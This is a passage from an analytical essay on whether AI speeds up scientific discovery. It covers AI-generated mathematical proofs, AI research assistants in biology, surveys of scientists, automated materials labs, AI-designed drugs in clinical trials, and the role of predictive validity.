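Once software can check a proof, the slow step is understanding it. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Thang Luong, who leads work on AI for mathematics there, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI makes breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Luong's colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

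The Riemann proof was hard to follow because Claude's code contained a great deal of unnecessary material. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic researchers used Claude to produce one version of about 300,000 lines that is easier to follow and another of about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has used several AI models to draft an explanation for human readers. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*, the draft had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked readable proofs of several steps. AI is therefore speeding up the explanation as well as the proof, but by much less.

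How much this delay matters depends on what mathematicians want from a proof. Many theorems in number theory begin by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code proves that form too, so those theorems now hold without the assumption, whether or not anyone has read the code. But mathematicians also valued the problem because they expected a solution to require new methods that they could use elsewhere. According to Understanding AI, the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to know whether it contains such methods. By contrast, human experts have already worked through OpenAI's zeta result, and one of them calls its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

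Institutions move more slowly still. The Millennium Prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted described the October release as the start of a process, because people need time to fit the results into what they already know. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences to help.

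A confirmed theorem may also be far from practical use. One of OpenAI's results concerns multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, an operation that takes up much of the world's computing. The school method takes about n³ steps, and the new method takes about n^2.25 once n is large enough. But according to a summary quoted by Mowshowitz, nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

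### Biology: better guesses, the same laboratories

Some empirical research comes close to the mathematical loop because the data already exist. Google's Empirical Research Assistance writes thousands of versions of an analysis program and keeps those that score best. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the system produced 14 models for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions that beat the combined forecast used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also produced 40 methods for analysing single cells that outscored the best human-designed ones on a public leaderboard. The system could test each idea in minutes because hospitals had already spent years collecting the data. A good score on old records is still weaker evidence than a proof, since a model may suit one epidemic and fail in the next.

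Most questions in biology need a new experiment. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues had spent most of a decade finding out how a family of antibiotic-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance genes. They had not yet published the answer when Penadés described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations two days later. The first was the team's own answer, that the genes travel in particles that pick up tails from different viruses and use them to enter new species of bacteria.

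Nobody tested Co-Scientist's answer in a laboratory, because Penadés's team had already done the experiments. The match between the answer and their results shows that the system can find a correct explanation that its users have not told it. It is weaker evidence of how long the research would have taken with the system's help. Google DeepMind thinks the insight would have saved the team years, which is plausible if they spent those years looking in the wrong places, but they would still have had to prove the explanation. They had also already learned which question to ask. Penadés told New Scientist that the pieces of the answer were already in print and that Co-Scientist had put them together.

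Gary Peltz at Stanford University tested Co-Scientist by having it look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Nobody knew which drugs would work. Peltz chose two from the literature and long experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. Peltz's laboratory tried them on live human liver cells. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and encouraged liver cells to regenerate. One of them, the approved cancer drug vorinostat, reduced one kind of scarring-related change in the cells' DNA packaging by 91%, according to Tech Times.

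This is a better experiment than Penadés's, but it tested only five drugs. If two of the five work and chance alone decides who picked which, both will be among Co-Scientist's three in 3 cases out of 10. The result gives little reason to think that the system chooses better than Peltz, but it does show that the system can choose drugs worth testing. No patient with liver fibrosis has benefited yet, and most drugs that work on cells in a dish don't work in the body.

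In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, introduced Robin, a system of agents that also analyses the results of experiments. Robin studied the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read the literature and proposed helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris. It then suggested drugs that might do this, and people tested ten of them on cells. Robin analysed the data, picked out a promising drug and proposed an experiment to find out how it worked. In the next round it suggested ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma and which worked even better.

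FutureHouse's project with its AI system Robin took about two and a half months from the first idea to a finished paper. Robin did most of the reading, choosing and interpreting, while people handled the cells and ran the tests. The drugs and the cell test already existed, which helps explain the speed. FutureHouse showed that ripasudil makes cultured cells clear away more debris, but did not test whether this protects patients' sight.

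All three projects looked for connections in published work, and two of them looked only for new uses of existing drugs. This suits AI, which can read far more papers than a person can. It also let the projects avoid some of the slowest work in medicine, such as designing a new molecule and showing that people can take it safely. AlphaFold and similar models help with that earlier work, but their predictions need testing too.

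Automated laboratories could ease part of the difficulty. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, points out that they can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Google DeepMind, which is investing in such laboratories, agrees that they suit only some fields and that cells still take time to grow. It concludes that in most disciplines the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening.

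### What scientists report

Measuring how much AI helps the average scientist takes broader evidence than a few striking cases. The largest attempt is *AI in Science: Early Insights*, which Mihai Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT published in September 2026. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, and catalogued about 2,690 specialised scientific models.

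On average, the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that makes them about 1.2 times as fast, which is useful but far less than the gains in mathematics. About 44% reported that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, and about 25% said it was shrinking.

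Checking AI's output uses up some of the time it saves. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. Codreanu adds that the time spent on checking varies a great deal between fields, because a proof can be checked against formal rules, while a predicted protein function needs a test in a living system.

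These figures have clear weaknesses. Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The respondents estimated their own savings, and few people know how long a task would have taken without help. The 15 million conversations show what people use Gemini for, but not whether the resulting science was right. Google sells the tools, so it benefits from a large estimate of the time they save. It has less to gain from the finding that bottlenecks have moved to the laboratory, although that finding supports its case for public spending on automated laboratories.

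OpenAI has done a similar study of its own users, with similar weaknesses. According to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026), OpenAI analysed 580,000 messages from 1,819 researchers and surveyed 251 scientists. The scientists estimated that ChatGPT let them work nearly twice as fast, and that coding would take about three times as long without it. About 45% had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. The researchers had all chosen to join a free programme for academics, and their messages were classified by software whose accuracy nobody checked.

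The two companies' estimates may agree, although they look far apart. If AI doubles the speed of certain tasks and saves seven hours a week, those tasks used to take 14 hours, or 35% of a 40-hour week. AI doesn't speed up the rest. By Amdahl's law, AI therefore makes the whole week's work about 1.2 times as fast, the same figure as before. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the overall speedup would be only about 1.5 times unless AI took over more of the week.

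A growing backlog can help scientists who can tell which hypotheses are the most promising, because it gives them more to choose from. It is a problem if the extra hypotheses are no better than the old ones or if choosing among them takes up the time that AI saved. Codreanu and colleagues counted scientists with growing backlogs but did not measure how good the hypotheses were, and neither company counted how many extra discoveries followed.

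### Could AI slow science?

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI could make individual scientists more productive and still slow science down. They observe that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously over the past century while progress has not kept pace, and infer that something other than the supply of papers limits progress. If they are right, producing papers faster would be like adding lanes to a motorway that leads to a toll booth. They also point out that people have been bad at predicting how new technology would affect old institutions. The Catholic Church, for example, welcomed the printing press because it expected printed Bibles to strengthen its authority.

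More papers could do harm by using up attention. Suppose a field's referees can carefully read 100 papers a month, and 5 of the 100 submitted are important. AI then triples submissions to 300 and doubles the important papers to 10. If the referees still read 100, chosen at random, they will find only three or four important papers, down from five, even though scientists have made twice as many discoveries. Peer review is already under strain, and Blekhman reports that journals can take months just to find willing reviewers. DeBardeleben expects contaminated literature to remain a problem however cheap reasoning becomes.

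Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about scientific understanding, because a model can predict well without being right about the cause. Astronomers, for example, once predicted the planets' movements by adding more and more circles to a system with the Earth at its centre. If AI makes it easy to keep patching a wrong theory, a field may take longer to abandon it. They also expect errors to spread, because many researchers use machine learning without knowing its pitfalls.

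Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined about 41 million papers in the natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics, and there was 22% less engagement among the papers that followed it. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data.

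Well-funded and ambitious scientists may adopt new tools first, so the study does not show that AI made them more productive. Most of the papers date from before AI agents existed, when using AI usually meant training a model on a large dataset. A system that reads the literature might have a different effect. The 5% narrowing is small compared with the threefold difference in output, so it supports a warning about science's direction more than a prediction that science will slow down.

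Another reply is that the slowdown may not be real. Progress is hard to measure, and a decline in progress per researcher may reflect more expensive tests. Fort and colleagues' study of American firms even suggests that breakthrough patents have increased per dollar of research spending. If ideas have kept their value and the problem is testing or markets, more ideas may do little good, but there is less reason to expect harm.

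The referee example also assumes that readers choose papers at random. If they were 1.5 times better than chance at picking important papers, they would find as many as before, and AI can help them choose. In mathematics, readers can already use the proof checker Lean to ignore any proof that fails its check. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves want scientists to use AI to look for errors, but they doubt that universities and funders will reward that work as they reward new papers. Their argument is therefore strongest in fields where a plausible paper takes almost no effort to write but is hard to test, and weakest where software can check results exactly.

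Alzheimer's research, which has long relied on the amyloid theory, shows what could go wrong. A system that learns from the field's literature could easily produce thousands of sensible hypotheses about amyloid, and laboratories would spend years testing them. It could also find a neglected result from another field, as Co-Scientist did when it connected scattered findings about viruses and bacteria. Google DeepMind acknowledges that agents tuned for caution drift towards what scientists already believe, while agents tuned for originality make more mistakes.

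## From a prediction to a working material or medicine

Experiments have confirmed only a few AI discoveries, according to Stanford HAI's annual review, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Predicted materials and medicines tend to stall at different stages. A promising material can spend years in scale-up, the work of making it cheaply and reliably in bulk, while a promising medicine often reaches clinical trials and then fails to help patients.

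### Materials

AI has sped up the early stages of materials development far more than the later ones. Nobody collects success rates for new materials the way the drug industry does for drugs, so the times and costs in this table are only rough orders of magnitude.

| Step | Usual time | Rough cost | Common reason for failure | Help from AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted structure | Hours | Dollars per candidate | The crystal is unstable or already known | Very large |
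| Synthesis | Days to months | Hundreds of dollars per attempt | The ingredients form something else | Moderate |
| Measured property | Hours to years | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars | The property is too weak or fades | Moderate |
| Scale-up | Several years | Millions of dollars or more | Large batches vary or cost too much | Small |
| Product | Several years | Often hundreds of millions of dollars | Buyers have a cheaper or better-proven choice | Small |

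In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced results from GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a crystal will be stable. A crystal is stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by separating into a mixture of other compounds. GNoME screened possible crystals, a slower physics calculation checked the most promising ones, and GNoME was then retrained on the results. Fewer than 6% of GNoME's picks passed the check in the first round, but more than 80% did by the end. The project produced 2.2 million candidates, of which about 381,000 were still stable when compared with one another. Researchers previously knew of about 48,000 stable crystals.

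Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals, so some of the predictions are right. But the check on the predictions was itself a calculation, for a perfect crystal at absolute zero, and it doesn't show how to make one. Energy alone also doesn't determine whether a material can exist, since diamond lasts at ordinary pressure despite being less stable than graphite. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's list in 2024 and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the listed compounds contained radioactive elements too scarce for any ordinary product.

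The A-Lab in Berkeley tried to speed up synthesis. Its software chose recipes by comparing each target with similar compounds in published papers. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the product with X-rays. If a recipe failed, the software tried another. In 17 days the A-Lab attempted 58 predicted compounds and reported making 41 of them, or 71%. Most of the other 17 failed because the reactions were too slow. The lab tried about 355 recipes, roughly 21 a day, and 37% of them worked.

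Chemists soon disputed how many of the 41 materials were new. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software had often matched the X-ray patterns badly. The predictions also assumed that each metal in a crystal has its own positions, but in real powders two similar metals often share the same positions at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the data better.

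The critics have the better case on novelty. The A-Lab showed that robots can handle powders and furnaces around the clock, which is harder to automate than mixing liquids. But once synthesis was faster, identifying the product became the bottleneck, and the automated check was not good enough for that. The same problem came up again in 2025 with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystals with requested properties. It designed a tantalum–chromium oxide with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made the compound and measured 169, which is fairly close. Another chemist then pointed out that a disordered form of it had been in the literature since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

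Once a compound exists, someone has to test whether it works. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory searched for a solid battery electrolyte, the material that carries charge between a battery's electrodes. Computers cut 32 million candidates to 18 in about 80 hours. Making and testing the best of them took months, and the whole project took about nine months. The resulting compound replaces much of the usual lithium with sodium, and a prototype using it could power a light bulb. A battery maker would also need to know how the compound behaves after a thousand charges. Some tests take even longer, such as a 10,000-hour test of a turbine alloy, which takes 14 months.

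Perovskite solar cells have been slow to scale up. Japanese researchers made the first in 2009. Other groups soon made very efficient ones, but these were tiny, and moisture, heat and light quickly ruined them. The British company Oxford PV shipped its first commercial panels in 2024. Buyers expect a solar panel to last about 25 years, but they have to judge whether it will from much shorter tests.

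### What automated laboratories can do

Automated laboratories work best when a robot can repeat an experiment with small changes and measure the result within hours. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes one called Clio, which mixes battery electrolytes and measures their properties, and another called SAMPLE, which assembles genes, makes the proteins they encode and tests them. In a project announced in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making protein outside living cells. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested them with its robots, and the cost of the protein fell by 40%.

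Prices vary from about $100 for a teaching kit that mixes coloured light to the $40 million that Carnegie Mellon University set aside for a laboratory that scientists can run remotely. Google DeepMind reports that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of such laboratories.

The best general measure of the speedup comes from Keith Brown's group at Boston University, which in 2025 collected published comparisons of software-guided experiments with simpler strategies such as random sampling. In the median case, the software-guided experiments needed a sixth as many trials to reach a given result. Robots can also make each trial faster. A group at North Carolina State University collected at least ten times as much data by continuously changing the chemicals flowing through its reactor and taking a measurement every half second, instead of waiting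 for each reaction to finish.

These gains apply only to finding, making and measuring a material. Suppose those steps take five of the 20 years from laboratory to deployment. Making them six times faster would cut the total to just under 16 years. The White House's hope of a tenfold cut, to two years, therefore depends mainly on shortening scale-up and the tests that customers require.

Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, write that an automated laboratory still wastes time because it runs too many rounds of experiments and each round takes too long. They propose replacing slow measurements with quick ones where possible. Within one family of alloys, for example, a quick hardness test predicts tensile strength, the pull needed to break a sample. The prediction fails if the metal contains hidden pores, because the hardness test only dents the surface and does not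 reveal them. Their software would estimate its own uncertainty and order the slow test only when the quick one might mislead. Hur and Lee are still building the laboratory, so they have no speedup to report yet.

They also cite a worrying 2025 study in which researchers gave AI agents false feedback by shuffling the outcomes of earlier experiments. The agents' next choices did not change, so they were relying on what they had read and ignoring the experimental results. Newer models may do better, but anyone who claims that an agent learns from experiments should run this test.

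Failed experiments are useful if someone records them. Ding describes a model that learned from old laboratory records, including the failures, to choose conditions for growing crystals. Its choices worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for human experts. Published papers would have been a poorer source, since scientists rarely write up what did not work.

One well-known estimate of AI's effect on materials research is not reliable evidence. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool had helped more than 1,000 scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. Economists and newspapers cited the paper widely, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Some older articles still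 repeat its numbers. Without them, the case that AI speeds up materials research rests mostly on results from individual laboratories.

### Medicines

Most medicines begin with a target, usually a protein that researchers think contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it and test it in animals. A company then tests it in people in three phases. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) description in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with an alternative in 300 to 3,000. If the results are good, the company applies for approval.

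In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published estimates for each step. The figures are old, but they cover every step on the same basis.

| Step | Years | Cost of one attempt | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 | $13.5 million | 51% |
| Animal and other laboratory safety tests | 1 | $5 million | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | $15 million | 54% |
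| Phase 2 | 2.5 | $40 million | 34% |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | $150 million | 70% |
| Application and review | 1.5 | $40 million | 91% |

Multiplying the last column gives about 4%, so a company has to start 24 projects to get one approved drug. That drug costs about $870 million, including the failures but not the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Other estimates of the total run from under $200 million to $2.6 billion, and IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) describes the dispute. Trials have slowed since 2010. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) puts the average time from phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years, compared with eight in the table.

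AI has helped most with the top row. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, typically takes 13 months to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, compared with about four and a half years by traditional methods. These are the company's own figures. If they are right, AI shortens the 16-year process by nearly three and a half years, making it about 1.3 times as fast. Making everything before phase 1 free would cut the cost of an approved drug by about a third.

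The table omits the step before its top row, which is finding out which protein to target. That step is science rather than engineering, and mistakes in it can go unnoticed until phase 2 trials.

### What AlphaFold solved

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what other molecules can attach to it. Finding a shape by experiment often took months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many proteins' shapes from their amino acid sequences about as accurately as experiments could measure them, and Google DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including drugs. Both models estimate the reliability of each part of a prediction, which helps chemists decide when to pay for an experiment.

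Flexible regions of proteins are still difficult to predict. Ding gives the example of the loops that antibodies use to grip their targets. These loops vary a great deal and are scarce in the training data. Ding also cites a study of protein design in which many designs passed a check with AlphaFold 3 and then failed in the laboratory. Drug designers also need to know more than a protein's structure. AlphaFold can help a chemist find a molecule that blocks a protein, but it cannot show whether blocking that protein will help a patient, or what else the molecule will do in the liver.

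Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, designs drugs with AlphaFold's successors. It had raised at least $7.7 billion by November 2026 without testing a drug in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. Drug companies keep early projects secret, so this isn't evidence of failure. But AlphaFold 2 was six years old by then, and better knowledge of protein structures had not quickly led to many new medicines.

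### AI-designed drugs in trials

*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a 2026 conference abstract by Haque and Sai-Palm, gives the newest careful count of AI-assisted drugs by trial phase. According to IntuitionLabs, which reports the abstract's figures, 117 drugs developed with some help from AI had entered human trials by 1 December 2025. Sixty had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. These are not success rates, because many of the trials were still running. A looser count puts the number in trials at more than 173 in early 2026.

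| Drugs | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered, to the end of 2023 (Boston Consulting Group) | 21 of 24, or 88% | About 40% |
| AI-assisted, small companies, latest three years (IQVIA) | 75% | About the same as similar companies |
| Whole industry, 2011–2020 (the trade association BIO) | 52% | 29% |

The phase 1 advantage looks real. If AI-discovered drugs had the industry's usual 52% chance of success, 21 or more successes in 24 would be extremely unlikely. The phase 2 figure has much weaker support. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a similar 40% from the research firm PitchBook, which counted only ten completed trials. Four successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

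*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, convincingly explains the difference. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate the molecule and how long it stays in the blood, and AI seems good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the molecule's target helps patients, and AI has not yet made predictions about that more reliable.

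But part of the phase 1 advantage may come from the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Andreas Bender, a specialist in computational drug discovery, and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. In *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, Roland (2026), who works for IQVIA, addresses a different worry, that AI is only helping weak drugs through phase 1. If it were, more of them would fail in phase 2, and IQVIA's data show no such increase. Roland adds that the sample is small and that success rates across the whole industry have not changed.

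A higher phase 1 success rate saves less than it seems to if the phase 2 rate is ordinary. A company wastes fewer phase 1 trials, but for each drug that works it still has to run about as many phase 2 trials, which cost more.

Some failures came from bad molecules and others from bad targets. Schrödinger, which is known for physics-based drug design, stopped a cancer drug in 2025 after two patients died from the treatment. BenevolentAI used its software to pick a target for eczema, and the resulting cream was safe but relieved neither itching nor inflammation in a trial of 91 adults. Verge Genomics chose a target for the nerve disease ALS in a similar way. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the drug never got beyond an early trial. A blood marker of nerve damage rose, though the company had expected it to fall.

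By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and the next decision, on the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, was due in early 2027. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Nimbus Therapeutics found the molecule by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with physics simulations and machine learning, but the company's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". A better molecule was enough because the biology was already known. Bristol Myers Squibb already had an approved drug that blocks the same protein, and zasocitinib beat it in a direct comparison.

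### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a harder test, because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. Insilico developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company's software picked a protein called TNIK, and a second program generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people raised no serious concerns.

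The phase 2a trial took place at 22 hospitals in China. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that 71 patients were randomly assigned to 12 weeks of either a placebo (17 people) or one of three doses of the drug (18 people each), and that neither patients nor doctors knew who received which. The trial's main purpose was to measure side effects, but the doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

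This result is encouraging, but the trial was too small to establish much. The highest dose was given to 18 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for their gain ran from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from the lead investigator's hospital, PUMCH, reports no serious safety problems and says all side effects went away when patients stopped the drug. But the trade magazine Drug Discovery and Development reports that seven patients left the trial because of liver problems, and that only 12 of the 18 on the highest dose (67%) finished the course, compared with 88% on placebo.

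The failure of ziritaxestat, an earlier drug for the same disease, is a good reason for caution. In a 12-week trial with 23 patients, it roughly halted the loss of lung capacity, while patients on placebo got worse. It also cut the substance it was meant to reduce by about 90%. Two phase 3 trials then enrolled about 1,300 patients, but the sponsors stopped both early because the drug did not slow the disease and more patients died on it than on placebo.

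Insilico gave rentosertib to its first phase 3 patient in September 2026. The trial will follow about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres for a year of treatment, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. Insilico had chosen the molecule by early 2021, so preparing and running the human trials will have taken more than eight years, compared with 18 months for the discovery.

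### Slow trials and wrong biology

Long trials and frequent failures are separate problems, though people often call both "the clinical bottleneck". Trials are long because testing takes time, and even a perfect understanding of the disease would not remove that limit as long as doctors and regulators wanted to see the result.

The failures mostly come from gaps in scientific knowledge. When companies gave a reason for abandoning a drug in phase 2 or 3 between 2013 and 2015, they cited lack of benefit in 52% of cases and safety in 24%. Some of those trials used the wrong dose or the wrong patients, but a large share of the drugs, like ziritaxestat, acted on the target as intended and the disease continued. Unexpected harm also comes from a gap in knowledge of the body. The gap existed when the project began, but the company discovered it only in the trial, several years and tens of millions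 of dollars later.

At Eli Lilly's success rates, 100 phase 2 trials lead to about 22 approved drugs. If every trial took half as long, those drugs would arrive sooner and developers could learn from the failures sooner. If better biology instead doubled the phase 2 success rate, the same 100 trials would lead to about 43 drugs, though none would arrive earlier.

For a leap on the scale of Apollo, the failure rate may matter more than the delay. Human trials and review take eight to ten and a half years, so a programme with a ten-year deadline has time for only one round. At Eli Lilly's rates, a drug that enters phase 1 has about a 12% chance of approval. A rich government could start trials of eight drugs at once, and if their chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. But eight drugs based on the same mistaken theory would probably all fail, as one amyloid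 drug after another did in Alzheimer's disease.

Gaps in the science can also make trials longer. Doctors could end a trial after three months if an early measurement reliably predicted how patients would be doing after three years. Such measurements exist for high blood pressure and HIV, but nobody has found a good one for most brain diseases. Verge's blood marker shows that a plausible choice may help very little.

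In medicine, then, the argument from Apollo goes wrong at premise 3. Many projects fail because of something nobody knew at the start, but they stop at testing, which makes testing look like the bottleneck. AI that only supplied more molecules for the same doubtful targets would not provide the missing knowledge.

### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well success in a cheap early test predicts success in real use. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley treat it as central to drug discovery in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They treat a cell culture, a mouse with an artificial disease or a computer model as a tool for deciding which drugs go forward, and measure the tool's quality by the correlation between the scores it gives drugs and how those drugs perform in patients. A perfect tool would have a correlation of 1 and a useless one 0.

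In a simple example, each candidate drug has some true benefit in patients, and these benefits follow a bell curve. A laboratory scores every candidate with a cheap test and develops the one with the highest score. The expected benefit of the winner, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

correlation × expected highest score among all the candidates

| Candidates tested | Correlation of 0.4 | Correlation of 0.5 |
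|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 |

A laboratory that starts with 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.4 can improve the winner from 1.30 to 1.54 by testing ten times as many. Raising the correlation to 0.5 instead improves the winner to 1.62, and matching that without raising the correlation would require more than 20 times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley find in their own model that a change of 0.1 in the correlation, which many drug researchers would consider too small to notice, can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates.

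This helps explain why drugs became more expensive while laboratory tools improved so much. By one estimate, new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make about 800 times as many molecules a year. But if results in mice were a poor predictor of results in patients, the extra molecules mostly gave researchers more drugs that worked only in mice. Scannell and Bosley add that good early tests tend to fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Drugs that cure an infected mouse often cure infected people, so researchers found many antibiotics quickly and then moved on to diseases that lacked such a reliable animal test.

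Companies can raise predictive validity by choosing better targets. A 2024 study found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. For example, people born with a weak version of the target's gene might seldom get the disease. Around 2011, AstraZeneca began demanding stronger evidence of this kind, along with proof that a drug reached the right tissue. The share of its candidates that got through phase 3 rose from 4% to 19%. Other changes at the company may also have contributed, but the rise did not require faster trials.

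To do the same, AI would have to get better at predicting what happens in people. It now mostly predicts shapes, binding and behaviour in cells. The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted by IntuitionLabs, says that choosing targets and predicting toxicity in humans remain largely unsolved. Several groups have built "virtual cell" models, which predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change, but Stanford HAI notes that these predictions still need laboratory confirmation. Even a perfect virtual cell would not fully predict how patients respond to a drug. Ziritaxestat acted on its target as intended, and patients still got worse.

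The lack of good training data is a serious obstacle. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 measured structures, each of which gave a clear answer. BIO's survey of a decade of drug development covers fewer than 10,000 programmes, many of which shared targets, and a failed trial often leaves it unclear whether the target, the dose or the choice of patients was wrong. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) describes the feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy. AI can get more out of genetic records, tissue samples and old trials than people have so far, and companies could help by releasing the results of their failed programmes. Some knowledge will still have to come from new experiments on human tissue and from small trials designed to test a target rather than to bring a drug to market.

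The clearest sign of progress would be a phase 2 success rate well above the industry's 29% for drugs whose targets nobody had tested before. If the true rate for AI-chosen targets were 50%, researchers would need roughly 40 completed trials to distinguish it from 29% with reasonable confidence. By the end of 2025, only eight AI-assisted drugs of any kind had completed phase 2.

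## Can AI do the engineering?

Engineering includes several kinds of work, and some of it needs no materials. The programme that fixed the F-1 engine's combustion instability included every kind. But people who use the argument from Apollo often take for granted the second half of premise 4, that AI helps little with engineering, testing and building.

| Step | Example from the F-1 injector | What it needs |
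|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A pressure wave must die out within 45 milliseconds | Thinking, and agreement between people |
| Design | Choosing a pattern of holes and baffles | Thinking |
| Analysis and simulation | Working out what sustains the spinning wave | Thinking, based on earlier measurements |
| Detailed drawings and code | Fixing the size, place and angle of 6,300 holes | Thinking |
| Manufacture | Making the plate and its copper baffles | Matter |
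| Test | Firing the engine and setting off a bomb inside it | Matter |
| Redesign | Tilting the oxygen jets away from the baffles | Thinking, once the test results are in |

Five of the seven steps are mostly thinking, which favours the view that AI will speed up engineering. But engineers go through design, manufacture and testing many times. If a part needs N rounds, and each round takes D weeks of design, M weeks of manufacture and T weeks of testing, then

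total time = N × (D + M + T)

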